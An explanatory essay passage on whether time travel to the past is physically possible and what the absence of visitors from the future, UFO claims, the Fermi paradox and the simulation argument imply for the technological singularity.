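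Titor's machine supposedly ran on "two top-spin, dual-positive singularities". He answered questions for about four months and predicted an American civil war in 2004 and a nuclear war in 2015, neither of which happened. The hoax has little in common with the technological singularity except the word. It contains no superintelligence, and in the 2036 he described, people grow their own food in small survivalist groups, although Vinge had expected the human era to be over by about then.

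### Travel to the future

Physicists have confirmed one kind of time travel many times. A clock runs slower when it moves quickly or sits lower in a gravitational field. In 1971, physicists flew atomic clocks around the world on airliners and found differences close to those relativity predicts. An astronaut who spends six months on the International Space Station comes home about five thousandths of a second younger than if she had stayed on Earth. On a spacecraft travelling at 99.5% of the speed of light, one year would correspond to ten years on Earth.

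In *Circumcomputers*, another message to the Extropians, Porter (1997) suggested using this effect to speed up a computer. The owner starts a long calculation, flies in circles at almost the speed of light, and returns to find it finished. The disadvantage, apart from the energy required, is that everyone left behind has aged as much as the computer. Vinge's bobbles have the same drawback, and neither method allows travel back in time.

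### Closed timelike curves

Travel to the past requires a closed timelike curve, a path through spacetime that returns to its own past. The paths that light could take from any event form a light cone, and anything slower than light must stay inside it. Neighbouring light cones normally point towards the same future, but gravity can tilt them. If the cones around a ring tilt far enough, a traveller could go round the ring and arrive back at the moment she left. She would never exceed the speed of light, and her watch would run forwards throughout.

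Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity, allows this. Kurt Gödel, better known for his theorems about the limits of mathematical proof, presented Einstein with an example for his seventieth birthday in 1949, as Nautilus' *A Nonlinear History of Time Travel* recounts. Others followed:

| Solution | What produces the curves | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's universe (1949) | All matter in the universe rotates | Our universe hardly rotates, if at all |
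| Rotating black hole (1963) | Spacetime twists around the spinning singularity | The curves lie deep inside, beyond a horizon that is probably unstable |
| Tipler's cylinder (1974) | An extremely dense, infinitely long cylinder spins very fast | Nobody can build an infinite cylinder, and a finite one might collapse |
| Thorne's wormhole (1988) | One end of the wormhole ages less than the other | It needs negative energy to stay open |
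| Gott's cosmic strings (1991) | Two infinitely long, very dense threads pass each other at high speed | Nobody has found such threads, and finite ones wouldn't work |

A solution shows only that a situation is consistent with the equations, not that it exists or that anyone could bring it about. In Gödel's universe the curves have always been there, so nobody could build them. Moravec commented that a practical time machine based on black holes would need about the mass of a galaxy.

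### Wormholes and negative energy

The wormhole is the time travel design closest to being a machine. Suppose that in 2100 engineers keep one mouth of a wormhole on Earth and put the other on a ship. The ship travels at almost the speed of light and returns in 2110, after only one year on board. Seen through the wormhole, the clocks at the two mouths still agree. Someone who enters the ship's mouth in 2110, when its clock shows 2101, therefore comes out of the mouth on Earth in 2101. If she waits nine years, she can watch her younger self go in.

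She can't use the wormhole to reach any date before the ship set out. The same is true of any machine that creates closed timelike curves where there were none before. Hawking pointed out that the history before its construction "is already fixed".

A wormhole would normally collapse before anyone could get through. Holding it open would require exotic matter, which has negative energy density and gravity that pushes outwards. All ordinary matter has positive energy, but quantum theory allows small exceptions. In the Casimir effect, for example, the space between two metal plates very close together has slightly less energy than empty space. Moravec described a wormhole design based on this effect. It needed a planet's worth of aluminium, spread into plates with the area of the Earth's orbit and held an atom's width apart.

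### Chronology protection

Hawking's chronology protection conjecture is that the laws of physics prevent closed timelike curves from appearing. He supported it with a quantum argument and a proof that a time machine built within a finite region of an infinite universe, without a singularity, requires negative energy. The proof rules out building such a machine from ordinary matter, including finite lengths of cosmic string.

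The quantum argument applies even if negative energy is available. Quantum fields fluctuate even in empty space. Just before the first closed timelike curve formed, some light rays could return almost to the moment they started and go round again. Hawking calculated that fluctuations following such paths would build up until their energy became enormous. That energy would bend spacetime and prevent the curve from forming. *Optical time travel* (2026) compares the process to an amplifier that keeps boosting its own output, and proposes a laboratory version with light. The experiment could show whether the reasoning holds for light, but it wouldn't test gravity.

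Thorne and Sung-Won Kim had found the same build-up of energy in 1991 but thought it would be harmless. They expected unknown effects of quantum gravity to stop it while the disturbance was still too small to measure. Hawking replied that they had measured the distance to the danger point incorrectly. By his calculation, quantum gravity would take effect only when the disturbance was already large enough to change spacetime completely. Without a complete theory of quantum gravity, nobody can say for certain who was right.

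The 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Machines* (2004) concludes that no one has conclusively proved time machines impossible. Physicists have found cases where the fluctuations stay small. A stronger theorem from 1997 shows that the usual calculation breaks down where closed timelike curves are about to begin, but this is a limit of the theory used for the calculation, so it doesn't prove that the curves can't form.

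Research in 2026 has produced results on both sides. In *Closed Timelike Curves from a Vacuum Traveling Wave*, Xavier (2026) constructed a model universe without matter or negative energy in which closed timelike curves develop from an ordinary beginning. This doesn't contradict Hawking's proof, which assumes that the boundary of the time-travel region originates entirely within a finite area, because the boundary in Xavier's model doesn't. The result weakens the case against such curves in general more than the case against a time machine of finite size.

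*A no-go theorem for closed timelike curves in globally null-foliated spacetimes* (2026) rules out closed timelike curves in a large class of universes, those in which a single series of light fronts sweeps through all of spacetime. Every traveller crosses the fronts in the same order, so nobody can return to one she has already passed. *Closed timelike curves in modified theories of gravity* (2026) describes a black hole in which an extra singularity keeps outside observers away from the region where time travel would be possible.

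General relativity alone can't completely rule out time travel to the past, since some of its exact solutions contain closed timelike curves. *Metric–affine gravity with dynamical chronology protection* (2026) concludes that any protection against such travel must come from physics that differs from Einstein's theory. Many physicists expect such physics to provide that protection, but this is a judgement about a theory that nobody has yet written.

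### Histories that have to be consistent

If closed timelike curves can form, physicists need a rule for what happens on them. In the 1980s, the Russian physicist Igor Novikov and his collaborators proposed the self-consistency principle, which allows only events that fit into a single, consistent history. A traveller can take part in the past but can't change it. If she tries to kill her grandfather, she will fail, because he survived.

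Physicists have tested this idea in calculations with billiard balls, which avoid the complication of free will. Suppose a ball is rolling towards a wormhole that will send it a few seconds back in time. The ball could come out, hit its younger self and knock it off course, so that it never enters the wormhole. Klinkhammer (1992) looked for starting positions that had no consistent outcome and found none. The older ball can instead strike a glancing blow that still lets the younger ball enter the wormhole, on exactly the path that leads to that blow.

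Many starting positions had infinitely many consistent outcomes. This avoids the paradox, but the ordinary laws of motion no longer determine which outcome will happen.

Hawking's conjecture is about whether closed timelike curves can form, and Novikov's principle is about what would happen if they did. *Closed timelike curves in PT-symmetric wormholes* (2025) describes the two as conflicting, but they are better understood as answers to different questions. If Hawking is right, there are no such curves for Novikov's principle to apply to.

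Under Novikov's principle, nobody could go back and change the date of the singularity. Stross's version of Bill Gates could only have caused delays that are already part of history. He would also have needed a way back to a time before his time machine existed.

### What greater intelligence could change

Stross's inference holds only if the laws of physics allow time travel. A superintelligence would be better than people at discovering and using what those laws allow, but it couldn't change them. If Hawking's conjecture is true, even the most intelligent machine possible couldn't build a time machine, because the laws of physics forbid it, as they forbid a perpetual motion machine.

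Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that the laws of physics allow a usable time machine. If she then becomes certain that superintelligence will arrive next year, the chance that somebody will build a time machine if it is possible rises, but the chance that anyone will ever build one is still at most 5%. The superintelligence would also need enough exotic matter, or a suitable black hole, and a reason to build the machine.

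She should also expect to learn the answer sooner. The dispute between Hawking and Thorne has lasted for decades because physicists have no complete theory of quantum gravity. A superintelligence might be well suited to finding one, though it might well prove that time machines are impossible.

The singularity hypothesis doesn't depend on time travel either. In every model of an intelligence explosion, each improvement comes after the one that made it possible. Even the equations that reach infinity on a definite date describe ordinary forward time, and the quantity that becomes infinite is capability, not a property of spacetime. A computer that used a closed timelike curve would help enormously in designing better AI, but this possibility gives no reason to expect a singularity until someone shows that such curves can exist.

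## What the absence of future visitors shows

Some people use time travel to argue that the singularity will never happen. They reason that people from a future civilization with unlimited technology could visit us, yet we see no visitors. Gresham College's *Time* calls this the "tourist from the future problem", or the cumulative audience paradox, because millions of travellers should turn up at events such as the crucifixion.

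Hawking instead took the same lack of visitors as evidence for his conjecture that the laws of physics prevent travel to the past. That conjecture implies nothing about how advanced our descendants will become. In a lecture, *Space and Time Warps* (Hawking, 1999), he asked why nobody had come back to tell us how to travel in time. Even if there were good reasons to keep us ignorant, he found it hard to believe that nobody would show off.

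The argument against the singularity has four hidden premises:

- Travel to the past is physically possible.
- Travellers can reach our time.
- Somebody who could make the trip would want to.
- We would notice the visitors.

The first of these is easy to miss in the phrase "unlimited technology", but no technology can break a law of nature. If any of the four is false, we should expect to see no visitors even if a singularity is coming. On the other hand, the argument needs only one careless traveller from any future century.

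### Searches for time travellers

Few people have looked for time travellers in an organised way. In May 2005 Amal Dorai, a graduate student at MIT, held a convention for them, but nobody there claimed to come from the future. Hawking held a party for them in Cambridge on 28 June 2009 and sent the invitations only afterwards, so that nobody could attend without a time machine.

No one came, and Hawking said he had "experimental evidence that time travel is not possible", as Walfisz reports in *The day Stephen Hawking threw a time traveller party* (2023). He still hoped that a copy of the invitation would survive for thousands of years and that somebody would use a wormhole to attend. But a wormhole time machine can't take anyone to a date before it existed, so his guests would have needed one that was already working in 2009. Their absence therefore doesn't show that people will never build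 one.

Nemiroff and Wilson (2013), in *Searching the Internet for evidence of time travelers*, looked for people who had mentioned something before anyone could have known about it. They needed new, unambiguous names that people would probably remember for centuries. They chose Comet ISON, discovered in September 2012, and Pope Francis, who in March 2013 became the first pope to take that name.

Twitter gave the most reliable results, because users couldn't backdate their posts and the search went back to the site's launch in 2006. Google was much less useful, because recent advertisements on old news pages made the pages seem to mention events before they happened. On Twitter, Nemiroff and Wilson found hundreds of mentions of the comet and thousands of the pope. All of them appeared after the names were public, except for a link to one blog post about a possible Pope Francis, which they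 judged to be speculation.

They also checked what people had typed into the search page of a NASA astronomy website between January 2006 and March 2009. The few searches for "ISON" were misspellings or unrelated.

Finally, in September 2013, Nemiroff and Wilson publicly invited time travellers to send a tweet or email dated August or earlier, using one hashtag if they could change the past and another if they couldn't. The researchers had already searched for the first hashtag in August and found nothing, so an old tweet containing it that appeared in September would have shown that the past had changed. They deliberately hadn't searched for the second, so that a message could already have been there without contradiction. They received no messages of either kind.

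These searches could easily have missed a real traveller. To show up in the Twitter search, for example, she would have had to post one of two names publicly before it came into use, and leave the post online until 2013. The method is also weak because people can guess a pope's name, as the blog post shows. A long random number generated only after the deadline would be a better test, because an early copy of it could hardly be a lucky guess.

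In *Why the Future Isn't Trading*, Awad (2026) looks for time travellers in prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A traveller who knew that an earthquake was coming could buy at 30 cents and make 70 cents on each contract. She would keep buying while the price was below $1, so Awad expects her trades to push the price to $1 as soon as the market opens. He finds no such jump among hundreds of thousands of settled contracts.

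The economist Marc Reinganum had argued similarly in 1986 that time travellers with savings accounts would drive interest rates to zero. Awad replies that a clever traveller would take modest profits and leave interest rates positive, so that she could keep earning. He thinks she would have no reason to hold back when betting on an earthquake, because the price can't affect the outcome. But buying everything at once would raise the price. She could make more by buying slowly, as traders with inside information do, and the market might then look normal.

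Awad's criticism of Hawking's party is more convincing. A closed timelike curve leads only to the events that lie on it, and there is no reason to expect one to pass through a particular room in Cambridge. He thinks markets avoid this problem because there are so many of them. But they have all operated on one planet within about forty years. If no time machine can reach a date before its own construction, they are all out of reach for the same reason, however many there are. Awad also accepts that his test can't detect travellers who arrive in a separate branch of history, as they might if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct.

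### Why nobody might come

The simplest explanation is that nobody has built a time machine yet. According to Popular Science (2002), no physically plausible design, including the wormhole, can reach a date before its own construction. Travellers could get around this limit only by finding an existing closed timelike curve, either natural or built by a much older civilization. This explanation accounts for all the failed searches without assuming anything about what travellers want.

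In an interview, NOVA's *Sagan on Time Travel*, the astronomer Carl Sagan suggested six explanations for the absence of known visitors from the future. For example, time machines might only go forwards, or trips might cost more the further back they go. Visitors might be invisible, or we might see them and call them ghosts or UFOs. Humanity might also destroy itself before anyone invents time travel. Only this last explanation fits the claim that the advanced future never comes.

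Mills, in *The Economics of Time Travel*, argues that we may not be worth the cost of the trip. He expects the main cost to be a huge amount of energy, and the main benefit to be knowledge that we have but our descendants have lost. They would come only if:

energy cost < chance that the knowledge is lost × chance that they depend on it × its value

Mills uses the number of people and records that hold the knowledge to calculate the chance of losing it. With m holders, each generation has a 1 in m chance of losing it. With 1,000 holders, the chance of losing it within 500 years (20 generations) is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. The chance is 88% with ten holders and 0.002% with a million.

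Many people usually hold the knowledge that a civilization depends on, so it rarely disappears. Mills gives one exception, a secret material called Fogbank that the United States used in its nuclear warheads. So few people knew how to make it that engineers later took over ten years to rediscover the process. The John Titor hoax also relied on the idea that a civilization can lose something it needs, since Titor had supposedly come back for an obsolete computer.

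Reviewers, whose comments appear with the article, objected that people might travel for other reasons. Historians would want to see the past for themselves, and others might want to change it. One reviewer doubted that a price of $10 billion a trip would deter Elon Musk. Another suggested that very small travellers would need much less energy. Mills accepts that many people would go for fun and that his assumptions are shaky. He says he wrote the article partly to entertain.

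His argument could explain why visits are rare, but it can explain why there are none only if it is true of everyone who ever has a time machine. It is weakest for a civilization that has been through a singularity, because such a civilization would probably have far more energy to spare.

Jackson (2025), in *Where Are All The Tourists From 3025?*, assumes that people build time machines, can reach our time and can change history. In his model, time travel eliminates itself. He groups possible histories by how many time machines people ever build in them. When travellers alter the past, they replace the current history with one that has one more machine or one fewer, with equal probability. These changes happen faster when there are more machines. A history with no machines is permanent because it has no travellers to change it.

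The number of machines therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who bets one dollar at a time and has to stop when she runs out. Jackson also assumes a maximum number of machines, so the total is certain to reach zero eventually. In his simulations this happened quickly when history started with three machines out of a possible four, and much more slowly with 100 out of a possible 499. He argues that the wait makes no difference to us, because all the changes happen in the travellers' own time and everyone else experiences only the final history. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven proposed an informal version of this idea in 1971.

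The result depends on Jackson's rules. If there were no maximum number of machines and each change were twice as likely to add one as to remove one, a history with three machines would have only a one in eight chance of ever reaching zero. If Novikov's self-consistency principle is right, nobody can change history and the model doesn't apply. Jackson questions whether time machines would keep running long enough for the process to finish. He calls the model speculative and offers it only as an alternative to concluding that time travel is impossible.

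Even if the model is correct, it doesn't show whether there will be a singularity. The final history might contain a superintelligence that never builds a time machine, or people might die out before they could build one. *Thermodynamics of Time Machines* (2013) proposes a milder mechanism that makes visits exponentially difficult but not impossible, so tourists would be very rare.

### How much the absence changes the odds

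Suppose there is a 50% chance of a singularity, a 20% chance that a singularity would lead to time travel, and a 50% chance that travellers would then reach our time and be noticed. Imagine 1,000 possible worlds that fit these figures. A singularity happens in 500 of them, 100 of those develop time travel, and in 50 of those we notice visitors.

We have seen no visitors, so we can rule out those 50 worlds. Of the 950 that remain, 450 (about 47%) have a singularity. The absence of visitors therefore lowers the chance of a singularity by less than three percentage points. The chance that anyone will ever develop time travel falls more, from 10% (100 worlds in 1,000) to about 5% (50 in 950).

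In general, if s is the original chance of a singularity and q is the chance that a singularity would lead to visitors we notice, the new chance is s(1 − q)/(1 − sq). In the example, q is 20% × 50%, or 10%. Starting from a 50% chance of a singularity, other values of q give:

| Chance that a singularity would lead to visitors we notice (q) | Chance of a singularity after seeing none |
|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% |
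| 10% | 47.4% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 0% |

The original argument works as a proof only in the last row, where all four hidden premises are certain. The top row is more realistic, because travellers probably can't reach a date before the first time machine existed. If they certainly can't, q is zero and the absence of visitors is not evidence for or against the singularity.

The example also assumes that only a singularity could lead to time travel. If there were a 5% chance of developing time travel without a singularity, and the same 50% chance of noticing visitors, the absence of visitors would also rule out some worlds without a singularity. The chance of a singularity would fall only to 48%. People who put that chance at 50% today already know that no visitors have come, so if they took this into account, they shouldn't lower the figure again.

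### UFOs as visitors from the future

Masters (2019), in *Identified Flying Objects*, suggests that the visitors are already here. Masters, a professor of biological anthropology at Montana Technological University, proposes that UFOs carry our distant descendants, who have come back to study their own evolution. People who say they have met the occupants of UFOs typically describe hairless beings that walk upright and have large heads and eyes but small noses and mouths. Masters argues that humans would come to look like this if long-term trends in our evolution continued. He considers this simpler than visitors from another planet, since we already know that humans exist, as David reports in *Are the aliens us?*

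But evolutionary trends don't have to continue. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, but human brains have not grown in the last 30,000. A singularity would make Masters's extrapolation even less reliable, because people who could redesign their bodies or live as software wouldn't have to look the way evolution would have made them.

A more ordinary explanation for why the reported beings look human is that human witnesses imagined them. Contributors to *Claim*, a thread on the sceptics' forum Metabunk, criticise a witness survey that they think Masters relied on. The survey mentioned "Greys", the popular name for such beings, before the question about what kind of being people had seen. Such leading questions can influence what people report.

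Robert Sheaffer, a UFO sceptic, told David that Masters takes witness accounts far too literally. The astronomer David Darling thought time machines were as reasonable an explanation as alien spacecraft, but saw no need for either because there is so little credible evidence of such craft. Hawking pointed out that UFO reports contradict one another, so some must be mistakes or hallucinations. He thought it more likely that all the reports were wrong than that people from the future were visiting us. The proposal also requires a time machine to have existed when the sightings began.

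Several kinds of evidence could test the idea. Tissue from a descendant of ours should contain human DNA, including useless leftovers such as our broken gene for making vitamin C, which we would have no reason to expect in a being from another planet. The absence of such DNA would prove less, because our descendants might have edited their genes. A detailed list of next year's earthquakes would be good evidence of knowledge from the future if somebody recorded it in advance. Researchers could also ask open questions of witnesses who had never seen a picture of a Grey. If those witnesses still described the same large-headed beings, the reports would be harder to dismiss as products of popular culture.

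### The silence of the sky

Vinge made a similar argument from the fact that we have not detected other civilizations. If any had gone through a singularity, we might expect to see some sign of them. The physicist Enrico Fermi had asked "But where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. In 1975 Michael Hart estimated that a civilization travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about 650,000 years. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so an early civilization would have had plenty of time to reach us.

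Sagan found the argument from missing time travellers "very dubious" and said it reminded him of the argument about missing aliens. But the lack of any sign of aliens is better evidence than the lack of time travellers, because spreading through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light breaks no known law of physics. It is also more relevant to the strong version of the singularity hypothesis, because Bostrom expected a superintelligence to expand through space, and that expansion might be visible from far away.

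The strength of this evidence depends on how many civilizations there have been. Suppose ten others reached our stage long enough ago, and close enough to us, for us to see what became of them. If each had an even chance of a singularity followed by visible expansion, the chance of seeing nothing would be 1 in 1,024. We would then have good reason to think such expansion is rare. But if we are the first civilization in our part of the universe, we can't learn anything from the silence about what happens after a singularity. Nobody knows which is true, because we have no other example of life from which to estimate how often it arises.

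Even if civilizations are common, we might see no sign of them because they usually destroy themselves before they develop superintelligence, or because their superintelligences don't try to expand or expand in ways we can't detect. If AI usually killed its creators, that alone wouldn't explain the silence, because the AI would survive them and could spread through space itself.

### Descendants who simulate the past

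Our descendants might also recreate the past on computers, which would not require time travel. In 2003 Bostrom used this possibility in his simulation argument. He considered civilizations with enough computing power to simulate the whole mental history of humankind, including the experiences of everyone who ever lived. He concluded that at least one of these statements is true:

- Almost all civilizations at our stage die out before they can run such simulations.
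- Almost none of the civilizations that could run them choose to run many.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The reasoning depends on N, the average number of simulated histories for each real one. If each history contains about the same number of people, simulated people make up N/(N + 1) of the total. For example, if one civilization in a hundred runs simulations and each of those runs 1,000 of them, N is 10 and about 91% of people are simulated. Without other evidence about which group we belong to, we should also put the chance that we are simulated at about 91%.

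Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's belief roughly evenly among the three statements, and did not claim that we live in a simulation. The argument assumes that simulated people would be conscious, a disputed assumption that mind uploading also depends on. It also relies on what we know about computing. If our world is simulated, the physics we observe may differ from that of the world where the computers are, so we can't be sure how many simulations that world could support.

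Bostrom's first statement resembles the conclusion of the missing-visitors argument, that the advanced future never comes. But he offers it only as one of three possibilities, and his reasoning doesn't depend on whether we have had visitors. If we live in a simulation, the people running it could visit by adding a character. They could also run a copy of our world ahead of ours and give that character true information about our future. So even a visitor who passed every test of foreknowledge wouldn't prove that anyone can travel to the past.
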